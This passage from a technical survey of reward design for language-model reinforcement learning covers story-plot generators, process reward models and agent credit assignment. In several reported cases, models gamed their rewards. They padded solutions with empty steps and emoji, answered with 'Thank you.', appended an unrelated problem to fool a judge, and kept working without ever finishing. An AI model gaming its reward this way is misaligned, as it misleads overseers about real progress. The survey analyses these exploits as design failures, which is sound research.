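With clusters, the network reached either goal more than nine times in ten from openings it had not seen in training. Without clusters, the same reward cut the network's success below the baseline, by more than half for "admire" and by about two fifths for "marry". Tambwekar and colleagues explain that the unrestricted network rarely happened to produce a verb from the next cluster, so its rewards were usually low.

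These figures also suggest that the unrestricted network did not learn to jump to the ending. It seldom reached the goal, and its stories averaged more than seven events, whereas a network that had learned to jump would have reached the goal often and in very few events. A network that fully maximized the reward would jump, but in the published runs the more visible effect of the clusters was that stories reached the goal more often.

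The clustered network's stories are shorter than the human-written plots, by about 35% for "admire" and 22% for "marry". The authors interpret this as reaching the goal sooner without jumping straight to it. The stories average about five events, so the generator doesn't always jump to the goal in one step, but many stories could still end after two or three events.

### What readers thought of the plots

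Events made of category names are nearly unreadable. Tambwekar and colleagues judged the existing network for turning them into sentences too inaccurate for a study with human readers, so they trained 26 people to translate the events instead. Two people translated each plot separately and then agreed on a final version. The translators had to stay faithful to the events, without adding details or choosing a better verb, even where that would improve the plot.

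The researchers then recruited 175 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and discarded the answers of 25 who failed a check or left questions blank. The remaining 150 each read a plot from the clustered network, one from the baseline and one written by a person, and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5.

Readers found that the clustered network's stories had a more plausible order of events than the baseline's and were more likely to follow a single plot. Both differences were significant at the 0.05 level. The sentences also seemed to fit their neighbours somewhat better, but this difference was not significant, nor were those in overall quality and enjoyment. The authors count the lack of change as a success, since training on a reward can easily damage qualities the reward doesn't measure. Readers still rated human-written plots above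 either network's on order, coherence and quality.

The gain in coherence is plausible, because a network that moves from cluster to cluster is more constrained than one that only predicts the next event. But the evidence is thin. The 150 readers saw only five plots from each network and three by people, so one or two unusually good plots could account for much of the difference, and the authors warn that five may not be representative. The result could also be partly due to chance. If the two networks' plots were equally good and the ratings of the nine statements were independent, two or more statements would still show a difference at the 0.05 level about 7% of the time.

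The selection of plots may also have helped the clustered network. Tambwekar and colleagues showed readers only plots of five to ten events. The clustered network's stories averaged 4.90 events when the goal was "admire", so some must have had four or fewer. Readers never saw these shorter stories, which are the most likely to have rushed endings.

The study also couldn't measure the quality of the language, since people had written all of the sentences. Still, readers rated the grammar of the clustered network's plots below that of the human-written ones. The researchers attributed this to empty slots, because both networks left out the object and the modifier more often than the original plots did, and it's hard to write a proper sentence around a subject and a verb that needs an object.

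### Low perplexity and unreadable sentences

Perplexity fell from 48.06 to between 5.73 and 9.78 with reward training, which appears to have preserved or even improved the networks' language. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that the reward refined the network's model of the story collection because it was derived from the collection's verbs. When the goal was "admire", however, the unrestricted network had the lowest perplexity but reached the goal least often.

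Perplexity on events depends heavily on how the designer defines an event. When Martin and colleagues trained networks on different versions of the same plots, perplexity was 749 with the original words, 167 after tags replaced people's names, and 54 after categories replaced the other words too. The last network scored lower because it had fewer and vaguer words to choose from, not because it wrote better.

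Martin and colleagues' printed formula is also peculiar. It uses only each word's share of the text, so word order has no effect. A text that uses eight words equally often has a perplexity of 8. If the word "empty" makes up half of the text and four other words make up an eighth each, the perplexity falls to 4. A network that leaves more slots empty and uses fewer verbs can therefore score better as its stories get poorer. Tambwekar and colleagues describe their own figure as a test of how well a network predicts unseen plots, which would be more informative. But they took their baseline from Martin and colleagues, and if they also took the formula, some of the fall in their perplexity may only reflect a narrower vocabulary.

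Either way, the figure describes sequences of categories, which still have to be turned into sentences for a reader. *Story Realization* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that does this and tests it on events from the generator of Tambwekar and colleagues, this time with science-fiction plots. The system tries several ways of writing a sentence, first looking for a similar event in its training stories and adapting the sentence that describes it. This worked for 94.91% of the events taken from human-written test stories but for only 55.71% of the generated ones, because generated events were often very different from anything in the training set.

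In one of those generated events, a "magnitude" is the subject of a verb of understanding, and the finished sentence reads "The multiplicity doesn't know the bounty off the bounty." Ammanabrolu and colleagues also had people rate the stories, and they acknowledge that the stories from both their system and the simpler one they compared it with were at times confusing.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the clusters work. They say that during training the network first generates an event, and the method then replaces its verb with one known to be closer to the goal. The subject and object were chosen to go with the original verb, so the new combination can be unusual. For example, if "the storm destroys the harbour" has to take a verb from the courtship cluster, it may become "the storm dates the harbour". The reward scores only the verb, so training makes such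 odd combinations more likely. The "magnitude" that understands things is consistent with this explanation, although a network without forced verbs might produce it too.

Such events also poorly match the sentences a translating network has learned from, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that the translation often undoes any coherence the plot had gained. In their own experiments, they drop the events and apply the verb reward to GPT-2, a language model that writes whole sentences. Swapping one verb for another in a whole sentence can produce nonsense if the rest is not rewritten.

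## Progress estimated as a change in the chance of success

The verb score gave Anna's meeting with her dentist the same credit as her meeting with Tom. A more direct way to score a half-written story is to have a generator finish it many times and count how many of the continuations end in a wedding. If 30 of 100 do when the story stops just before Anna meets Tom, and 45 of 100 do when it stops just after, the meeting gets a credit of 0.15, the increase in the estimated chance of a wedding. Meeting the dentist would probably get a credit close to zero.

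Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, applied this idea to mathematics problems, where success is a correct final answer and a step is one line of the solution. Process reward models, which score each step, already existed, but reinforcement learning with automatically labelled ones had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. Setlur and colleagues argued that these models measured the wrong quantity.

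### What a step is worth

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the value V(s) of a partial solution s is the policy's probability of reaching that answer from it. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the policy has added step a. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Earlier process reward models used Q as the reward for a step, which mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position it started from. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the problem with beam search, a procedure that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. In their example, a step from a strong position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from a weak position raises it by 0.20. The absolute values below are invented to fit these changes, and the search can keep two of the three steps.

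| Step | V before | Q after | Advantage | Q + 0.5 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good step, strong position | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.850 |
| Poor step, strong position | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.625 |
| Good step, weak position | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.650 |

Ranking by Q keeps both steps from the strong position, including the harmful one, and drops the other approach. Adding half the advantage to Q reverses the order of the last two rows. If the search could keep only one step, the one with the highest Q would be the sensible choice. The advantage helps when the search can keep several, because two continuations of the same opening are likely to fail for the same reason.

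### Whose chance of success

In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues give each step the combined score

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where π is the generator in training, α is a weight, and μ is a second policy, the "prover", whose chance of success measures the progress.

Using the generator as its own prover makes the update larger than with the outcome reward alone but doesn't change its direction. The advantage A^π is Q^π minus V^π, and V^π is only a baseline because it doesn't depend on the step chosen. The update therefore uses (1 + α) Q^π instead of Q^π.

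A very strong prover is not much better, because it can solve the problem from anywhere. Its chance of success hardly changes whether the generator takes a real step forward or merely restates the question. A very weak prover fails in both cases. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for provers in between, and found that "best-of-K" policies are a convenient family. These draw K solutions from the generator and keep a correct one if there is one. If the generator succeeds with probability p, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

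Suppose a good step leaves the generator with a 0.30 chance on an easier problem and a bad step leaves it with 0.10, while on a harder problem the chances are 0.03 and 0.01. The gap between the good step and the bad one then depends on the prover:

| Prover | Gap on easier problem | Gap on harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Best of 4 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Best of 32 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

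Best of 32 nearly always solves the easier problem, so it can't separate the steps there, but it separates them well on the harder one.

A wide gap is useful only if the prover and the generator broadly agree about which steps are good. Setlur and colleagues call a prover "complementary" when it meets both conditions. For an idealized update with exact values and small steps, they prove that the generator's improvement is at least roughly proportional to

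Var(A^μ) + E[A^μ A^π]

with both terms taken over the steps the generator would choose. The variance measures how well the prover separates the steps, and the second term turns negative when the two policies disagree. (The last two lines of the published proof have a minus sign between the terms, but the line before them and the authors' explanation both require a plus.) Nothing in the bound requires the prover to be better than the generator at solving problems, so a weak model can help to train a stronger one.

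The advantage under a prover is also a change in potential, with V^μ as the potential. If each step were credited with all later progress rewards as well, V^μ would be only a baseline, and the choice of prover would affect only the noise. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own advantage alone, so the choice of prover affects more than the noise, and the 1999 guarantee does not cover the method.

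Training can then push the generator toward the worse of two steps if that step is better for the prover. Take α = 5, the weight used to train the paper's smallest model. A step that gives the generator a 0.5 chance of success but lowers the prover's by 0.05 scores 0.25. A step that gives the generator a 0.3 chance but raises the prover's by 0.05 scores 0.55, so the update favours the second step even though the generator is less likely to succeed from it.

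### Estimating the chances and training the verifier

The exact probabilities are unknown, so Setlur and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They generated complete solutions, cut each one after every line, and had the model finish the solution 20 times from each cut. Their estimate of Q at each cut was the share of those 20 completions whose final answer matched the known one.

Such estimates are rough. If 14 of 20 completions are correct, the estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.10, so a real change of 0.05 between two neighbouring lines can't be distinguished from noise. Sampling 20 completions for every line during training would also take a lot of compute. The researchers therefore collected more than 300,000 partial solutions with their estimates for each base model, and fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the estimate from the text. They applied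 the formula above to the predictions to get the values for best-of-4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. They call the result a process advantage verifier, or PAV.

When a failed solution had started well, they looked for the "first pit", the first line after which no completion succeeded, and concentrated their sampling on partial solutions that ended at or before that line. Covering more solutions worked better than drawing more completions from each partial solution when the budget was small, but worse when it was larger.

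*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites a comparison in which labels from sampled completions were often worse than human labels. Part of the reason may be that a model can reach the right answer after a wrong step. Setlur and colleagues would not necessarily consider it an error to reward such a step. They argue that a step reward shouldn't measure mathematical correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. Their reward therefore doesn't measure how the steps read.

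### Results with Gemma 2

The 2024 experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers compared beam search guided by a PAV with the usual method of generating N complete solutions and choosing the one that an outcome verifier scores highest. Beam search was 8 to 10% more accurate. It also needed less computation to match the accuracy of the usual method with 128 solutions. The results section says it needed 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest, but the abstract gives a range of 1.5 to 5 times.

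The choice of prover affected the results largely as the theory predicts. For the 2B model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In tests that used the three models as provers for one another, the 27B model gained more with the 9B model as its prover than with itself as prover.

They used reinforcement learning only on the 2B and 9B models. Training with the PAV raised accuracy by 11% and 15% over the starting models. Final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with an outcome verifier alone (more than 6% according to the abstract), and the PAV-trained models matched the outcome-trained models' accuracy after about a sixth of the training. The 2B model was the best prover for both sizes, although the models in training soon overtook it.

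The PAV also kept the solutions more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2B model trained on outcomes solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar. The PAV-trained model stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-trained one for every number of attempts up to 128.

These gains depended on rewarding the change in the chance of success. When the researchers replaced A^μ with Q^μ, the model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which has a high Q under a capable prover but doesn't advance the solution. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens, whereas current reasoning models often write thousands per problem, so it's less clear how much a PAV would help them.

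### SHAPE and the cost of long solutions

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) work with these longer solutions without a trained verifier. They divide each solution into 8 or 16 segments, cutting where the model is most uncertain about its next token. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately eight times, using at most 16 tokens each time. The potential Φ is the share of these answers that are correct. It measures whether the model could answer at that point, whereas Setlur and colleagues let the model continue its working first. A sound but half-finished derivation can therefore have a potential of 0.

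Each segment then receives

R + α [γₖ Φ(next) − Φ(current)]

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3. The discount γₖ depends on the length of the segment. It falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.9 as the segment grows to a chosen reference length, and stays at 0.9 beyond that. If the potential rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a very short segment earns a bracket of about 0.25, and a long one earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.175. Ai and colleagues call the missing part a "reasoning tax". It is largest when the segment is long and the model already has a good chance of answering correctly.

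They compared SHAPE to GRPO with outcome rewards and to MRT, a 2025 method that also estimates potentials but has no length-dependent discount. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
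| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

SHAPE was the most accurate and the most concise method on all three models. MRT had already achieved 60 to 76% of the saving in tokens, so the discount can't account for most of it. The discount still contributes, since the first model's solutions to two sets of competition problems grew by 13% and 22% when Ai and colleagues fixed γₖ at 0.9 regardless of length.

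### Whether the 1999 guarantee survives

Ai and colleagues introduce their reward as potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that a variable discount changes the original objective. Adding up the brackets over a whole solution shows how:

Φ(end) − Φ(start) − Σ (1 − γₖ) Φ(sₖ₊₁)

The sum at the end vanishes when γₖ = 1, but with a smaller γₖ it depends on the route the solution took. *Length Value Model* points out that the guarantee requires the same discount in the shaping term and in the return. SHAPE does not discount the outcome reward. Discounting it by the same factors would restore the telescoping, but the objective itself would then favour short solutions.

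The guarantee would fail even without the discount, because Ai and colleagues do not set the potential of the finished text to zero, and they credit each segment only with its own change in potential.

The tax was meant to favor brevity, but it also penalizes checking an answer after finding it. Consider two correct solutions of equal length, each with four long segments. In one, the model finds the answer in the first segment and uses the other three to check it, so the potential goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. The brackets add up to 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. In the other, the model does no checking, and the potential stays at 0 until the last segment, so the total is 0.9. At α = 0.3, the second solution's reward is higher by 0.09, which is small next to the reward for a correct answer.

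Ai and colleagues replace the lost guarantee with a proof that a correct solution always has a higher total reward than an incorrect one if α is below 0.5. A policy therefore can't score well by writing short wrong answers. But the proof compares individual solutions, and a policy produces a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Suppose one policy writes long segments and is right 60.5% of the time, while another writes segments half as long and is right 60% of the time. If the potential averages 0.6 after each of eight segments, the total reward averages about 4.88 for the more accurate policy and 4.91 for the more concise one. The best policy can therefore change, though in this example accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

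A stronger discount does more damage. With eight trial answers, the smallest proportional improvement is from 7/8 to 1, so γₖ must stay above 0.875 for the bracketed term to be positive for every improvement. When Ai and colleagues lowered the minimum γₖ to 0.7, accuracy collapsed. They call this mathematically inevitable, but that is too strong, because a minimum of 0.8 is also below 0.875 and they report no collapse there.

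Other papers rely on the theorem more cautiously. *TACO* (2026) scores a tool call by comparing the correctness of trial answers before and after it. The paper uses policy invariance to justify the form of the reward, but does not claim it as a guarantee for the whole method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the chance of completing a proof only as a guide for designing step rewards, because the true chance is unknown.

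### Progress over many turns

An agent that searches the web or operates software acts in turns, and each action returns a result that the agent didn't write. *TreeHCA* (2026) therefore defines Q for an agent as an average over the possible results of an action. The change in V after one particular result depends partly on luck, so a sensible search that happens to return nothing useful can lower V.

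Finishing a long search task 20 times from every turn would be slow. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid it by measuring how predictable the known answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model gives the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Its distance from zero, plus a small constant, is the remaining gap d, and the credit for the turn is

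log(d before / d after)

Halving the gap always gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the answer was nearly certain or still unlikely. Each turn also gets part of the credit for the next two, because a search often only lists links and the evidence appears when the agent opens a page.

With a four-billion-parameter model, TRACE averaged 34.0 on four search benchmarks, compared with 29.5 for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it averaged 38.1, compared with 32.5 for GRPO. The controlled comparisons used single training runs, and TRACE's score depended on its settings. On one benchmark, it scored 28.9 when credit was spread over the widest range of turns tested, below GRPO's 30.0.

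An answer can become more predictable without the agent becoming more likely to succeed. For example, a page that mentions the right name among fifty others may make that name more predictable but not help the agent choose it. The measure also depends on which model's predictions it uses. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on a method that uses the probabilities of the policy being trained, so the measure changes as the policy learns.

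*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures progress without estimating a probability. Its main tasks come from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications in which automatic checks test whether the agent has done what the user asked. A request to move one alarm and switch off two others has three checks. ProCredit runs the checks after every turn and rewards the change in the share passed, so the agent earns credit for moving the alarm but not for reading the list of alarms.

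A four-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% for GRPO and 67.5% for the best method that used only outcomes. The lead over the best outcome-only method shrank to 0.2 points for a 35-billion-parameter model, which failed less often and so had less to gain from partial credit. Ma and colleagues also trained the smallest model with the same total score for each attempt but without assigning credit to particular turns. It completed 65.4%, slightly below GRPO, so most of the benefit came from crediting progress at the turn where it happened.

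Their results on discounting seem to conflict with SHAPE's. Using γ = 0.95 instead of 1 lowered completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. The two findings are compatible because ProCredit's discount also reduced the outcome reward for early turns, while SHAPE leaves that reward unchanged. The tasks also differ. A reasoning model can often cut repetition from its working and still reach the answer, but an agent that skips a necessary turn leaves the task unfinished. Ma and colleagues found that the losses were mainly on the medium and hard tasks.

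### The need for a checkable result

All of these methods depend on a result that a program can check. The methods of Setlur and colleagues and of Ai and colleagues need the correct answer to each training problem. Tao and colleagues' method needs a correct answer short enough for its probability to be meaningful, and they tested it only on questions with such answers. ProCredit needs no reference answer, but its checks must also work on a half-finished task, and if they all pass only on the last turn, the method has no progress to credit. In theorem proving, the proof checker Lean takes the place of a known answer.

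Ai and colleagues name creative writing as a field where progress would be hard to measure this way. The marriage generator is a partial exception, since a program can detect the marriage verb in sampled endings. But the program would count an ending as a success even if Anna married a man who had drowned two sentences earlier, so a step that made such endings more common would be rewarded as progress.

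## How generators earn step rewards without making progress

Estimating the chance of success takes many trial completions, so designers often use a process reward model that scores each step for correctness instead. But a correct step may not bring the solution any closer to an answer. If every correct step earns a positive score and the designer adds up the scores, the generator can earn more by writing more steps, as in the story with five engagements.

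### Rewards that grow with the number of steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model they trained with PPO on MATH problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned a score between 0 and 1 from the process reward model. One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were single words or emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer, and reaching it takes well over a hundred steps.

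The model's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% in the first pass through the training problems. Training on the outcome reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

Part of the failure comes from how Gao and colleagues labelled steps. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight completions from that point reached the right answer. An empty step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it usually gets the same label as the step before it. The process reward model did score the emoji steps much lower than the opening ones, but the generator still gains reward by adding any step that scores above zero.

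The same thing can happen when the step reward measures something other than mathematical correctness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small reasoning models that earned a reward for each sentence consistent with a source text. They began to write sentences that were correct but added no information.

A reward for structure does not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward that gives 3 points to any solution with at least three lines of working. On grade-school problems, the trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average. Its correct solutions were longer than its wrong ones (6.47 lines against 5.51) and had arithmetic in a larger share of their lines, so the model was probably not just padding. This fits the explanation above, because lines after the third earn no extra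 reward.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to stop the total from growing with length. Let rₖ be the process reward model's score after step k of a solution with K steps. Their Clip reward for the step is

min(rₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. No step can earn more than zero, and a step that scores below the threshold costs something. Their Delta reward is

rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, rₖ for k = K − 1, and 0 for k = K

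The sum over the whole solution telescopes to r₁, however long the solution is.

In this invented example, a short correct solution has four steps that score 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. A padded version inserts 20 filler steps, each scoring 0.60, before the last step. A second padded version has the same filler but ends in a wrong answer, and its last step scores 0.10. The threshold is 0.70 and a correct answer is worth 5.

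| Reward | Short, correct | Padded, correct | Padded, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 8.55 | 20.55 | 14.70 |
| Clip | 5.00 | 3.00 | −2.60 |
| Delta | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0.90 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

With plain sums, the padded wrong solution earns more than the short correct one. Clip and Delta both score the short solution well above the padded one. Clip also penalizes the filler, but only because the filler scores below the threshold. It would not penalize filler that scored 0.75. Clip can also penalize sound work on difficult problems, where ten correct steps that the process reward model scores at 0.60 would lose a full point.

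Delta's step rewards telescope when summed, as they do in potential-based shaping. But exact shaping leaves only a constant set by the prompt, while Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the generator chooses, so the 1999 theorem does not cover Delta.

Potential-based shaping and process advantage verifiers subtract the old value from the new one, so filler that leaves the value unchanged earns no reward. Delta also reverses this order, giving each step its own score minus the next step's score. When PPO updates the tokens of step k, it counts only the rewards from that step onward, which add up to rₖ plus the outcome reward. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score rather than for its improvement on the previous step.

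Delta removes the reward for simply adding steps, but it still favours steps that look safe. For example, if a filler step scores 0.9 and a real step scores 0.8 because it is harder to judge, Delta gives the filler 0.1 more credit. The real step then has the higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand and compared the returns. When the return was a plain sum of step rewards, adding nonsense steps at the end ("Step done") or repeating a middle step raised it enormously. Clip and Delta both limited the return. Two older remedies did worse. With a fixed deduction per step, padding still raises the return whenever the filler scores more than the deduction. Dividing the total by the number of steps gives an average, which the generator can raise by repeating a high-scoring last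 line such as "The answer is: 110".

Clip and Delta together stopped the step reward from damaging training, but made it only slightly useful. With both, the small model reached 31.4% in training, compared with 30.6% from the outcome reward alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference on MATH ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and from +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled.

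*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its highest earlier level. If the confidence rises, falls and then recovers, the recovery earns nothing, so the generator can't be rewarded twice for the same gain. However, a solution that comes close to the answer and then goes wrong keeps the credit for coming close.

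### The lowest score instead of the sum

A chain of reasoning with one false step usually fails, however good the other steps are. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore replaced the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return for step t is

min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

The three solutions in the table have lowest scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10. Extra steps can't raise a solution's lowest score, so padding never increases its reward.

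The sum of step scores can be positive for a wrong solution even when the process reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. In one training example, a solution with a wrong answer had a total of +2.54. Its first three steps were planning and scored well, and the next six were actual working, some of it wrong. The return counted from each planning step was positive, and the return from each working step was negative. The update therefore made planning more likely and working less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training with sums collapsed at training step 25, even when the final answers to a tenth of the problems were also checked.

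When each response was scored by its lowest step reward, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of a seven-billion-parameter model did about as well on five sets of mathematics problems as a model trained on known answers. But at step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't take into account that nothing follows. If that opening is the only step, its score is also the minimum, and the response isn't penalized for leaving the problem unsolved.

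Cheng and colleagues found this failure in every run that relied only on the process reward model. Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented it in their main runs and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on known answers alone. Most of that difference came from one small competition set, where accuracy was 82.5% rather than 60.0%, so the evidence that checking prevents empty answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

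### Rules about format

Some exploits don't depend on how the designer combines the step scores. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models that judge each step in words and then give a verdict on the whole solution. In their simplest setting, this verdict, scored 1 or 0, was the generator's only reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero.

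The generator had learned to add a different problem, one it could solve, after its answer. One question asked how many minutes a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204, but the generator answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and repeated the multiplication. The reward model scored the matrix problem and gave the whole text full marks.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the text had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With these rules, a seven-billion-parameter generator trained with the best reward model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. A learned judge can therefore be a good source of reward once the designer has blocked the easy exploits.

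The rules did not prevent padding when step scores were part of the reward. In another version, the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward and the verdict made up 60%. The generator solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The later solution takes three steps to rewrite a number that the earlier one rewrites in one. Both reach the right answer, but the later one also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it.

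Padding a solution with correct steps raises the reward only slightly, because the reward here is an average. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the spread of rewards in the group, so when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, these small differences determine the whole update.

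A different way of averaging led to the opposite exploit. When Rahman and colleagues gave each correct step 1/n and each wrong step −1/n in a solution of n steps, the generator put its whole solution in one step. A ten-step solution with two wrong steps earns 0.6, but a one-step solution earns 1 if the judge approves it. The judge still tried to read the single step as several, but it usually marked the first as correct, which was enough to earn credit. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse into one step when they used a baseline that penalized solutions with more steps.

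Both exploits are possible because the generator decides where a step begins. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) recognizes steps by literal markers such as "Step 1" and acknowledges that a model could split one large step into many small ones to get more text rewarded. The method shortens the rewarded part of the solution, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Designers can also penalize padding directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalizes close matches. This discourages restatement but doesn't penalize new, irrelevant facts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 when the process reward model flags a loop in a solution that misses the exact answer, and 0.5 when the solution has no boxed result. A solution that reaches the exact answer gets no deduction for looping.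 Such rules work against exploits the designer has already seen, and each new exploit tends to need another rule.

### Good scores for wrong solutions

A fluent solution can earn a high process score and still be wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to maximize an expression in four variables. The model assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. Its steps were orderly, and the solution received a process score of 0.736.

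The PROGRS method samples several solutions to each problem and centres the scores of the wrong ones. A correct solution keeps its process score S as a bonus, while a wrong one gets S minus the average score of the wrong solutions in its group. In the example, that average was 0.643, so the wrong solution's bonus fell from 0.736 to 0.093. PROGRS then adds a multiple of the bonus to the usual GRPO comparison of outcomes.

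With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 74.9% on a set of 500 MATH problems. Without centring it reached 67.8%, less than the 69.7% of an outcome-only run that sampled twice as many solutions per problem. Results were less consistent with a seven-billion-parameter model. PROGRS was the most accurate on three of six sets, but on another it scored 57.0% while an outcome-only run scored 66.0%.

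Centring strengthens the reward for being right, because Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the same number from every wrong solution in the group and nothing from the correct ones. This has the same effect as giving every correct solution an extra 0.643 (before weighting). They argue that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, which would be true if they subtracted that number from every solution. Their own comparison supports the view that centring does more than reduce noise. Subtracting one average from all the solutions gave 63.8% on the 500 problems, while PROGRS with the same number of samples gave 74.1%.

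Centring prevents process scores from making wrong answers attractive as a class, but the generator can still raise its score by favouring some wrong answers over others. When every solution in a group fails, the outcomes provide no signal and the process scores alone decide the update. This helps if the highest-scoring failure is the closest to the answer, but if it is only the most fluent, or contains the most safe filler, training makes that style more common.

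### Agents that keep working and never finish

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Its tasks were to choose clips, order them, trim them, and finish the sound and transitions (a task they call Fine Cut). A language model scored each of the trained model's turns as +1, 0 or −1. The outcome reward came from automatic checks and a different language model, depending on the task.

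The researchers compared each turn's score with scores from the same turn in other attempts at the task, so a longer attempt did not simply accumulate more points. The agent still learned to prolong its work. When the turn scores had a fixed weight of 0.5, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell.

| Training | Average score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt |
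|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| With turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| With turn scores, decaying weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

Late in training, the fixed-weight agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before delivering anything. The judge's instructions may explain why. A turn could earn +1 for finding new information relevant to the task, while a routine file operation earned 0, so looking at the footage again could earn more than saving the answer. The penalty for repetition applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command with the same result three turns in a row, so a small change to the command avoided it.

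Zhao and colleagues fixed this by reducing the weight of the turn scores during training. The weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to 0.0625 by update 25 and was 0 from update 30 onward. The last 20 updates therefore used only the outcome reward, so an agent that never finished no longer earned reward for its good turns. The early guidance still helped on Fine Cut, where attempts often run to more than 60 turns. On the other three tasks, the result was about the same as with the outcome reward alone (0.568 against 0.559).

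The agent keeps some of what it learned earlier, even after decay. The final agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as an agent trained only on outcomes, and it hit a limit more often. The schedule is also hard to choose in advance. Zhao and colleagues picked the interval after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they trained each version with only one random seed, so another task might need a different interval.

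### Repetition that ends in the right answer

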